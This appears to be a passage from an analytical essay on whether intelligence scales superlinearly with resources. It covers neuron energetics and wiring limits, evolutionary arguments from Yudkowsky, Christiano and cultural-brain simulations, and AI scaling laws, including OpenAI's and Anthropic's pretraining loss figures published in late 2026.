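A human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Kverková and colleagues note that a brain's energy use grows linearly with its number of neurons. Doubling the neurons would therefore raise a person's resting energy needs by about a fifth. This energy demand does not cause diminishing returns, because the last billion neurons use as much energy as the first. If ability scales as a power of the number of neurons, it scales with the brain's energy supply by the same exponent.

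Distance is a more serious obstacle. Signals travel between neurons along fibres called axons, which have to be longer in a larger brain. A thicker axon carries signals faster, but according to Scientific American, doubling its width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40 per cent. If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, its axons become 1.26 times as long and must become about 1.6 times as wide to keep delays unchanged. Each axon then takes up 3.2 times as much space in a brain only twice as large.

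As real brains grow, their axons thicken, but too little to prevent longer delays, and wiring still takes up a growing share of the volume. Larger brains also divide into more specialised areas, with many connections inside each area and few between them. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, regards this specialisation as a way of coping with size rather than a sign of greater intelligence. It has a drawback, because people whose brain areas communicate by more direct routes tend to have higher IQs.

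Evolution could shorten the distances by making neurons smaller, as it did in primates and birds, but only up to a point. Neurons produce their signals with molecular valves that sometimes open at random. An axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres has so few valves that one accidental opening can set off a false signal, and the thinnest axons in the cortex are close to that size. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who helped calculate this limit, expects "a law of diminishing returns" rather than a hard ceiling. Larger brains also have at least one advantage, because their signals have more possible routes, so each signal carries more information and neurons can fire less often.

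### Would a larger brain take longer to train?

Gros proposes a limit on brain size that comes from training time rather than anatomy, based on the rule that training computation grows as the square of a network's size. If an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, a brain twice as large would take four times as long, or 60 years. By the rule that playing strength is proportional to size, the larger brain would eventually beat an ordinary one in two contests out of three. But artificial networks often make most of their progress late in training, so the larger brain might lag behind for its first 40 or 50 years, and natural selection would be unlikely to favour it.

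The figure of 60 years is based on both brains doing the same amount of computing each year. A brain with twice as many connections, all working at once, does about twice as much, which cuts the time to 30 years. With Neumann and Gros's exponent of 0.62 for the best network size in Connect Four, doubling the size takes about three times the computation, or 23 years for a brain that computes twice as fast. Either delay would still be a disadvantage for an animal that has to survive and reproduce in the meantime.

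Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues note that species with larger brains generally mature later and have fewer young. They attribute this to the energy that a large brain diverts from growth and reproduction, and Gros concedes that energy may have limited human brain size. Comparisons within our species might separate the energy explanation from Gros's. By his rule, a child whose brain is 10 per cent larger than average would need about 18 years to reach the stage that others reach at 15.

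### Why more neurons should help at all

An IQ puzzle takes a minute and requires almost no stored facts, so it is not obvious why extra neurons should help. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count* largely rejects the idea that they help by storing more examples. A gifted beginner will do better than people who have practised thousands of such puzzles, despite having fewer examples in memory.

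The essay's preferred explanation is that brains have more concepts than neurons and must store several concepts in the same cells. With more neurons, the concepts overlap less and are easier to tell apart. In a simple model where each concept is a random pattern of activity across *N* neurons, the average squared overlap between two concepts is 1/*N*. Doubling the neurons halves this interference, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows as *N* when measured in power and as the square root of *N* when measured in amplitude, neither of which is superlinear. However, errors can fall much faster than the noise does, so some tasks might show superlinear gains before performance levels off.

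A friend quoted in the essay suggests that more neurons provide a richer language for describing the world, just as drawing a curve with more short straight lines gives a closer fit. For a smooth curve, doubling the number of lines cuts the error to a quarter, so accuracy, measured as the reciprocal of the error, has an exponent of 2. But this advantage disappears as problems get more complicated. With *d* independent inputs, halving the spacing in every direction takes 2^*d* times as many pieces, so the exponent is 2/*d*, which is 1 with two inputs and 0.2 with ten.

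The friend also suggests that a brain with more neurons than it needs can represent the right answer in many ways, and so finds one of them sooner. This would make larger brains learn faster, though it doesn't imply a particular exponent. Gros expects larger brains to learn more slowly.

Connections are a more promising source of superlinear returns, as they were in artificial memories, but brains have no room to link every neuron to every other. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse. Its neurons are also larger, but according to Changizi they cannot grow enough to stay equally well connected. If a neuron's connections increase in proportion to its volume, total connections in the cortex of non-primate mammals grow as the number of neurons to the power 1.69, but only in direct proportion to the mass of the cortex. If ability depended on connections alone, it would then be superlinear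 in the number of neurons. The poor performance of cows and large rodents counts against that, and crows and ravens, which perform best for their brain size, have small, closely packed neurons.

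## The argument from human evolution

AI forecasters focus more on the contrast between chimpanzees and people than on crows, which do well with small brains. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated only five or six million years ago. Yet people have landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. The gap suggests that a modest increase in the resources devoted to intelligence can bring enormous returns.

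Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of this argument. His resource is cumulative selection pressure, the total natural selection for intelligence that has acted on a lineage. He uses this rather than brain size because he thinks most of the difference between the species comes from better algorithms. He infers that intelligence has followed a "linear or moderately superlinear" curve as selection pressure accumulated. He argues that if blind natural selection obtained such returns, a mind that can redesign itself should do at least as well, and each improvement would speed up the next. The exponent of this curve would describe how intelligence responds to selection, but not what a larger brain or computer can do.

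### Reading the curve from fossils

Yudkowsky's evidence is mainly about timing. By his dates, 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the one before, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. He admits this assumes the two steps were of similar size. In support, he cites preserved tools, campfires, the shape of the throat and the growth of the brain, which all seem to him to show linear or slightly better than linear progress.

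Only brain volume comes with usable numbers. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, put the ancestral australopiths at 400 to 500 cm³. Chu (2024), in *Human brain evolution in a Malthusian economy*, gives typical volumes of 925 cm³ for *Homo erectus*, 800 for its early relative *Homo ergaster* and 1,400 for *Homo sapiens*. The result depends on which of the two middle figures stands for the brain of 1.8 million years ago:

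| Volume 1.8 million years ago | Growth per million years before | Growth per million years after |
|---|---|---|
| 925 cm³ | 148 cm³, or 25% | 264 cm³, or 26% |
| 800 cm³ | 109 cm³, or 20% | 333 cm³, or 36% |

Brain volume growth in cubic centimetres accelerates with either figure. Percentage growth accelerates with the smaller figure but is almost constant with the larger one. Yudkowsky acknowledges that brain volume is only a proxy for intelligence.

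Elapsed time is also only a proxy for selection. The more early humans did with their brains, the more their competition with one another would have depended on intelligence, so selection for intelligence probably intensified. If intelligence and cumulative selection both grew as time to the power 1.5, then intelligence grew linearly with selection. If cumulative selection instead grew as the square of time, then intelligence grew as selection to the power 0.75. Yudkowsky accepts that the record is consistent with strictly linear returns, with rising selection pressure causing the apparent acceleration.

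He does not accept that returns fell steeply, because if the returns on each mutation had collapsed, the evolution of intelligence would almost have stopped. He relies on a result from genetics. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of *N* it needs about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. An advantage a hundred times smaller has a 0.06 per cent chance and takes about 87,500 generations, nearly half of the 200,000 or so generations since the split from chimpanzees.

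However, this puts a lower bound only on fitness returns, not on cognitive returns. A small cognitive gain can bring a large gain in fitness if, for example, everyone prefers to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer. Yudkowsky mentions this case and agrees that it would weaken his inference. Culture could have the same effect, since a slightly better memory adds more to fitness when there is more to learn from other people.

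### Missing rivals and lucky planets

Yudkowsky also argues that if returns to selection had fallen sharply, the leading species would have slowed down and others should have nearly caught up. Millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest, but no living animal comes close to people in intelligence.

But humans had close rivals until recently. By Chu's dates, *Homo erectus* survived until about 110,000 years ago and Neanderthals until about 40,000 years ago. The wide gap we see today between humans and other living species may reflect the extinction of these rivals as much as the way intelligence scales with resources.

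Another difficulty is that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study its history. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten or a hundred hours on average. Almost all fail. The few who succeed spend, on average, about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour locks, so one cannot tell from their times which locks were harder. Similarly, a step in our own evolution might look quick only because our lineage was very lucky.

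Yudkowsky's answer draws on work by Robin Hanson and by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Steps as improbable as the hard locks should be spread roughly evenly over the planet's history, so one is unlikely to fall in a period as short as the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. This answer holds for the period the argument depends on, but luck could still hide great difficulty in earlier steps. Yudkowsky suggests that such a step might lie between spiders and lizards.

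### Why brains grew

Yudkowsky's separate argument about hardware starts from the fact that brains grew while their algorithms improved. If extra thinking is worth little, a mutation that lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20 should lead natural selection to shrink the brain, just as a household with enough light uses efficient bulbs to cut its bill. Yudkowsky concludes from the growth that better algorithms raised the value of additional brain tissue, and that neither the cognitive return on size nor the fitness return on cognition was falling sharply. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which people may spend more on lighting after it becomes more efficient.

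A small model shows how much this proves. Let a brain of size *b*, running algorithms of efficiency *A*, do *Ab* units of thinking. Let the benefit be (*Ab*)^β and the energy cost *kb*. Natural selection then favours the size that maximises

(*Ab*)^β − *kb*

For any β between zero and one, that size is proportional to *A*^(β/(1−β)), so better algorithms always favour a larger brain. Under logarithmic returns the best size does not change, and it shrinks only if returns flatten faster than a logarithm. The exponent determines how much better the algorithms must become to quadruple the brain:

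| Exponent β | Improvement in algorithms needed for a fourfold brain |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | ×1.6 |
| 0.5 | ×4 |
| 0.25 | ×64 |
| 0.05 | about ×270 billion |

The growth of the brain is therefore evidence against very low exponents, but it is consistent with ordinary diminishing returns. If β were above one and energy use were the only drawback of a larger brain, there would be no optimal size. Once brains were large enough for their benefits to outweigh the energy they used, they would keep growing until something else limited them.

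Larger brains can also evolve without better algorithms. In Chu's model, families with larger brains gather more food but also need more to live on, and their share of the population rises whenever the extra food exceeds the extra need. This can happen even if each further increase in brain size adds less food than the last and requires more. Stone tools or fire can start the process by making a brain of a given size more productive. Making food easier to obtain has the same effect in the formula above, because a lower *k* enlarges the brain even under logarithmic returns.

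Yudkowsky concedes most of this. He says the evolutionary record provides very little quantitative evidence about what a larger brain with unchanged algorithms would achieve, though it does refute the claim that human intelligence required a hundredfold increase in hardware on top of better algorithms. Nor can we use the record to separate how much larger brains improved cognition from how much better cognition improved fitness. Even the fourfold increase in brain size is hard to interpret, because the difficulty of giving birth to large-headed babies may have prevented the evolution of larger brains whose benefits would otherwise have outweighed their drawbacks.

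Neanderthals make that last explanation less convincing. Chu puts their typical brain at 1,475 cm³, slightly larger than ours, and some reached 1,750 cm³. Human heads had evidently not reached a fixed limit, and Yudkowsky infers that recent selection for larger brains was weak. He allows that one of the two returns may have levelled off. Markov and Markov point to a related archaeological pattern, in which brains grew rapidly during the Early Palaeolithic while tools hardly changed. Later, culture developed much faster while brains stopped growing and even shrank a little, so increasing brain size cannot explain that acceleration.

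### Culture and the aims of selection

The main rival explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, attributes much of our species' success to it, and Hanson also gives culture the largest role. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which Henrich co-wrote, applies the term to products that no individual could invent in a lifetime, such as complex tools and methods of making food safe to eat. A Moon landing is plainly such a product, so comparing it with a chimpanzee's achievements means comparing the stored work of thousands of generations with one animal's problem-solving.

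The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. His starting point, as summarised in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, is that natural selection favours fitness, which only sometimes rises with intelligence. Chimpanzees' lives depend little on technology, science or accumulating culture, so selection did little to improve their abilities in these areas, even though simple changes might have improved them greatly. Christiano noted that humans outperform chimpanzees by a much smaller margin at the tasks for which selection did shape chimpanzees. On this account, the human leap came from a change in what selection favoured and reveals little about the returns to steady effort. AI developers consistently pursue useful abilities, so they should find the simple improvements early and make smoother progress.

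*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a reply to Christiano, separates general cognitive skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at the general and social skills but seriously lack the cultural ones. No other animal has even a rudimentary language, not even parrots, which can pronounce words. If the early steps towards culture were easy and useful, it is odd that no other species took them. One commenter thought it obvious that simple changes towards culture existed, because humans evolved through them. The commenter thought the real question was whether AI developers would overlook similar changes, which the history of apes cannot answer.

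### Simulating brains and culture together

Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest why half-developed culture is rare. They simulated 50 groups, each starting with ten individuals, for 200,000 generations. An individual could learn alone, filling a certain share of its brain on average, or copy someone else and acquire most of what that person knew. Its knowledge could not exceed its brain size. Knowledge reduced the risk of death, brought more offspring and allowed groups to grow. Larger brains increased the risk of death. For an individual with no knowledge, the chance of dying before it could reproduce rose with the square of brain size, from 25 per cent at size 50 to 100 per cent at size 100.

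Copying failed when nobody had knowledge worth copying, so even in populations that began with only copiers, individuals who learned alone soon took over. Copying returned only after they had built up a stock of knowledge. Knowledge, brain size and group size could then each increase the others. This feedback required almost perfect copying in populations that began with solitary learners, but a fidelity of about 85 per cent could be enough in those that began with only copiers. It was also more likely if individuals were already good at learning alone, if the environment rewarded knowledge well, and if the most knowledgeable had only slightly more offspring than the rest.

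This explanation assumes only that a brain's capacity grows in direct proportion to its size and that the drawbacks of a larger brain grow faster. The runaway growth comes from accumulating knowledge, so a species can pull far ahead of its relatives without superlinear returns to brain tissue.

Markov and Markov built a similar simulation in which the food needed to support a brain rises only linearly, with parents needing two more units per child for each extra unit of memory. Individuals begin with no memory, and at first any memory is a slight burden because there is nothing to remember. Eventually an individual invents a useful trick and has just enough memory to keep it. Selection then favours more memory, which preserves more tricks, and this starts a runaway increase in both.

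Brain growth still stopped. The penalty for memory kept rising in proportion to its size, but the benefit rose more and more slowly because larger memories took longer to fill. By the end, an average individual knew about 4 per cent of the group's culture. When Markov and Markov lengthened the average life from 27 years to 52 in a version with competing groups, the number of skills each individual knew rose from 16 or 17 to 36 or 37. That corresponds to an exponent of about 1.2 for life span, but brains and culture also changed, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the extra years.

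One of their results supports Christiano. Skills that helped only the group as a whole did not start any brain growth unless groups competed with one another, so a trait can greatly benefit a species without natural selection favoring it.

The two models suggest that culture would matter less as a way to save resources for a mind whose hardware needs grow linearly with its size, as a computer's roughly do. If the resources a brain needs rise with the square of its size, one brain of size ten needs as much as a hundred brains of size one, so it is more efficient to spread discovery over many small brains that copy one another. If needs grow linearly, ten small brains save nothing over a single brain ten times as large, and the single brain doesn't have to communicate. In Markov and Markov's simulation, the remaining limit is learning time. A machine that could copy skills directly into memory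 would largely avoid that limit too, although it would still need new skills to copy.

### Was language a one-time gain?

If culture explains the gap, perhaps the leap cannot happen again. On this view, a species crosses a threshold once it can accumulate knowledge, and larger brains or better algorithms will not let it cross the same threshold twice. Yudkowsky presents this objection and disputes it at length. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for much the same view as the objection. It says that natural selection had one unusual bottleneck, the passing of knowledge between generations, and that progress became vastly faster once culture got around it. The essay finds no reason to expect sudden jumps in capability as a general rule.

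Yudkowsky replies that people may be 1 per cent of the way past the threshold and not 99 per cent. We pass on skills slowly and imperfectly through speech and writing, whereas machines could copy a skill exactly and run thousands of duplicate Einsteins that share their thoughts. He then considers the answer that the first 1 per cent might matter most. Suppose a civilisation's results depend on its largest pool of shared work. If each of *N* individuals adds a share *c* of their work to the pool, its size is *cN*, and without any sharing it is just one person's work:

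| Individuals | Share of work that accumulates | Largest pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 100% | 100 million |

For the large population, increasing sharing from zero to 1 per cent multiplies results a million times, while increasing it from 1 to 100 per cent multiplies them only another hundred times. A thousand individuals who share perfectly also achieve less than 100 million who share poorly. Most of the gain would then have already happened, though a further hundredfold increase would still be large.

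The answer changes if returns depend on how much knowledge survives each generation. Suppose every generation keeps a fraction τ of what its parents knew and adds a fixed amount *g*. Knowledge then levels off at *g*/(1 − τ). At 85 per cent fidelity that is 6.7 times what one generation can discover, at 99 per cent it is 100 times, and at 99.9 per cent it is 1,000 times. A given increase in fidelity therefore adds more knowledge the closer copying already is to perfect, and a machine that copied perfectly would be limited only by storage. Nobody knows which account is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky observes that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing did, which would be strange if language had already provided most of the benefit.

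Another supposed threshold is generality. Perhaps a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable, just as any general-purpose computer can imitate any other. Yudkowsky finds this argument much weaker. Some people cannot learn linear algebra. If such a person were immortal, they could simulate John von Neumann with pencil and paper by following written rules, and still not understand linear algebra.

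Whether further thresholds lie ahead also depends on how thoroughly evolution has explored possible designs. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a blog post, argues that a dramatically better design is unlikely because neural circuits have evolved for hundreds of millions of years and many separate lineages reached similar solutions. But natural selection can miss good designs when their half-finished versions are useless. Yudkowsky gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed some large thresholds, but doubts that such a young species has crossed them all.

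### Dividing the credit

The exponent of a power law relating achievement to brain size, fitted to chimpanzees and humans, depends mostly on the date of the comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that humans achieved ten times as much as chimpanzees 50,000 years ago and achieve a million times as much today. If the human brain is four times as large, the exponent was 1.7 then and is 10 now. Human brains did not grow in that time, so the entire rise comes from something else, mainly accumulated knowledge and the number of people who add to it.

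That leaves the original tenfold gap, which brain size doesn't fully explain either. Better algorithms account for part of it, and so does culture, since even people living 50,000 years ago had inherited a great deal of it. The share due to size alone is unknown and could easily correspond to an exponent below one.

Culture cannot be the whole explanation, however, because it needs a brain that can use it. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that transfer skills directly from brain to brain, and expects that they would still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Better brains and accumulated knowledge multiply each other's effects, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. A modest improvement in learning ability may have been enormously useful to a species on the verge of accumulating knowledge, but much less useful to one that was far from that point or long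 past it.

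## Computing power and the performance of AI models

Engineers can change the size of an AI model and almost nothing else, which nobody can do with a raven's brain. They train one design at many sizes and record how well each version predicts text. The results lie on curves smooth enough to forecast a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, before it is trained.

### Loss, compute and the floor

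To measure pretraining loss, researchers run a model on text it was not trained on and record the probability it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

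The usual scaling law for loss, *L* = *L*∞ + *AC*^−*a*, has a floor *L*∞ because no model could predict every word of a text. Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 came from a fit without a floor in 2020. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included one and fitted separate terms for the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

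*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so the formula gives the best division of any budget between a larger model and more data. With the best division, the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.154, which is −(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28):

| Training operations | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
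| 6 × 10^21 | 0.485 | 2.175 | |
| 6 × 10^22 | 0.341 | 2.031 | 6.6% |
| 6 × 10^23 | 0.239 | 1.929 | 5.0% |
| 6 × 10^24 | 0.168 | 1.858 | 3.7% |
| 6 × 10^25 | 0.118 | 1.808 | 2.7% |

Increasing compute by a factor of ten thousand cuts the avoidable loss by three quarters but the total loss by only a sixth. The choice of scale matters even here. The reciprocal of the avoidable loss has an exponent of 0.154 throughout, while the reciprocal of the total loss has an exponent of about 0.02 in the middle row and a smaller one in the rows below.

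Both studies' advice to engineers is now out of date. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow about as fast as model size, and their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times as large that had used similar compute. A change of method can therefore lower the loss at a given level of compute, which matters when comparing models from different years.

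### Three explanations of the exponent

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, offer one explanation for how loss falls as models grow. They treat a network as dividing the space of possible inputs into small patches and fitting a linear function on each. If the data vary in *d* independent directions, *N* parameters give patches with a width proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). The error within a patch grows as the square of its width, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so loss falls as *N*^(−4/*d*).

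On this theory, the exponent depends on the data and hardly at all on the network's design. It could exceed one only for data with fewer than four dimensions, and language has many more. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for parameters would imply about 53 dimensions, and Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34 about 12. Both estimates are for broadly similar text, so the fitted exponents cannot confirm the theory without a separate measurement of the data's dimension, *d*.

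In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that prediction consists of many separate skills, that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the *k*-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(1+α), the skills missing from a network that has only the first *n* add an amount proportional to *n*^−α to its loss. If every skill requires the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the network's total number of parameters, *N*, and this loss falls as *N*^−α.

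This theory predicts that loss falls with a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. A network needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill, so the rarest skill it can learn from *D* tokens has a frequency proportional to 1/*D*. If α is the exponent for parameters, the number of skills learned grows as *D*^(1/(1+α)), and loss falls with an exponent of α/(1 + α). Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, which predicts 0.25 for data, and they found 0.28. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.076 for parameters, which predicts 0.071 for data, but they found 0.095, which is larger than the exponent for parameters. Michaud and colleagues also trained networks on a collection of small logic puzzles. The networks mastered each puzzle abruptly, yet the average loss followed a smooth power law, much as smooth practice curves can hide sudden steps.

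On this account, returns diminish only because each new skill is needed less often than the last. A network twice as large has twice as many skills, so returns to size are linear in the number of skills, but they are strongly sublinear when measured by loss.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers a third explanation, based on how networks store what they know. Language models represent far more features than they have dimensions (separate numbers in each internal representation), so the features must overlap. As with concepts that share neurons in a brain, doubling the number of dimensions (the model's width) halves the average squared overlap. If the overlap causes most of the loss, doubling the width also halves the avoidable loss, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.9 in several families of openly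 available models. When depth grows in step with width, the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of width, so an exponent of 1 for width becomes about a third for parameters, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34.

Training the same networks on very different data would distinguish these theories. Under the first two, simpler data or a different spread of skill frequencies should change the exponent. Under the third, strong overlap between features should keep the exponent for width near one across a wide range of data. The overlap theory also implies that the power law ends once a model is wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. None of the three theories leads to an exponent above one for language, for either parameters or compute.

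### The records published in late 2026

AI companies long kept the losses of their best models secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that tracking loss is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that laboratories should use it in shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of the evaluation group METR, analysed OpenAI's figures. OpenAI had tested 13 models on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

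GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761 and an unreleased model reached 0.732, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-3.5 typically assigned the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 per cent for the unreleased model.

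Most of the improvement came at the end. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the losses and found that they fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the multiple could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Cotra and colleagues left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit.

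Anthropic answered on 4 December with a curve of its own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is by the first author of the 2020 scaling study, who is now the company's chief science officer. The losses in 机器之心's report allow a rough calculation of the pace:

| Period | Models | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
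| February 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| April to September 2026 | Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5 | 0.250 to 0.243 | 0.017 |
| August to November 2026 | unreleased models | 0.238 to 0.225 | about 0.05 |

Released models show little acceleration in 2026, even including Fable 5.2, which has the lowest loss among them at 0.237. Only the three unreleased models, which cover three months, show a clear acceleration. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers also found Anthropic's speed-up less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies tested on different data, so losses of 0.237 at one and 0.761 at the other can't be used to judge which model is better.

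### Acceleration over time and returns to compute

Both companies' charts have the date on the horizontal axis, so neither shows a scaling exponent. Raschka asked for the same plot with training operations on that axis, but OpenAI has not published one.

The exponent of a scaling law can stay constant however much progress accelerates. If loss is always proportional to effective compute to the power −0.05, reducing it from 0.90 by 0.022 takes 1.6 times as much effective compute, and reducing it by 0.156 takes about 45 times as much. Under this law, OpenAI's loss would have followed the two lines that Cotra and colleagues drew if its effective compute had grown 1.6-fold a year until February 2026 and 45-fold a year afterwards. The returns to compute would have been equally poor in both periods. The true law for OpenAI's code may have another exponent, and a floor, which would change both multiples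 but not the reasoning.

Estimating an exponent from successive models is risky even when their compute is known. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. Kaplan's explanation, according to 机器之心, is that algorithms have improved so quickly that they now account for most of the gains. If two models use the same compute and the later one is better, no power law with a finite exponent can fit both. Chess programs presented the same problem, because better software made faster hardware look harmful.

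Effective compute could itself grow superlinearly with actual compute, because some innovations help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for Mixture of Experts, a design that activates only part of a network for each token. Suppose it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Actual compute grows 100,000-fold between the two, while effective compute grows about 364,000-fold, which is an exponent of 1.11. But if loss falls as effective compute to the power −0.05, it falls as actual compute to the power of only −0.056.

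### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

Under a power law, each time compute grows by the same factor, loss falls by a smaller absolute amount, so the law alone cannot explain the break in 2026. Better algorithms are the obvious candidate, and the modest size of Anthropic's training runs directly supports that explanation. For OpenAI, this explanation mostly leaves open why the better algorithms arrived together.

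In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a mundane answer. OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months then passed before the training behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a large run or several overlapping ones. On this view, OpenAI repaired its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary improvements, and then used computing power it had previously lacked a method to exploit. The writer regards this as the null hypothesis, without insisting that it is true, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

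The timing fits the explanation that OpenAI's recent steep improvement came from catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the much older GPT-4.5. After so long with little progress on this measure, OpenAI had plenty to catch up on. If the explanation is right, the average of the flat years and the steep one is a better guide to OpenAI's long-run pace than either alone, and improvement should slow once the company has caught up.

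AI may also have sped up the research itself, which would have large consequences if gains feed back into further gains. The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent doubling in the pace of improvement to AI's help, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings. Both companies should also have had access to help from AI, yet Anthropic's loss shows a much weaker break, which is a reason to look for a cause particular to OpenAI, such as the backlog. Both causes may have contributed, since AI could have helped to clear the backlog.

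Part of the break could also be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the published figures do not correct for this. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens leaves more to predict in each one, which would hide some of the progress in 2024 and exaggerate the later contrast. The tokenizer change could not by itself produce a steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement might explain the shape of the whole curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the set of test code is small.

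### Similar loss, different ability

Even a perfect record of loss would leave out much of what makes a model useful. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Loss measures the state of the model before that second stage. The effect is plain from the losses and capability scores in 机器之心's report, which come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

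| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict code almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Epoch's scale, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, or prediction error, of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3. One of Kaplan's objections to relying on loss alone is that a safety rule blocking models below a certain loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

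The mismatch went the other way in 2026, when OpenAI's loss dropped steeply but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one compiled by METR showed a break. On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a hypothesis to explain this, which Techkoll summarises. Besides their loss, models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and they can write freely on the benchmarks behind both indexes. A company can therefore raise its scores for a while by improving the use of extra tokens, with little change in loss, and later improve the loss while its progress in using extra tokens slows. The hypothesis fits the table, since o1 and o3 differ from GPT-4o mainly in having learned to reason at length.

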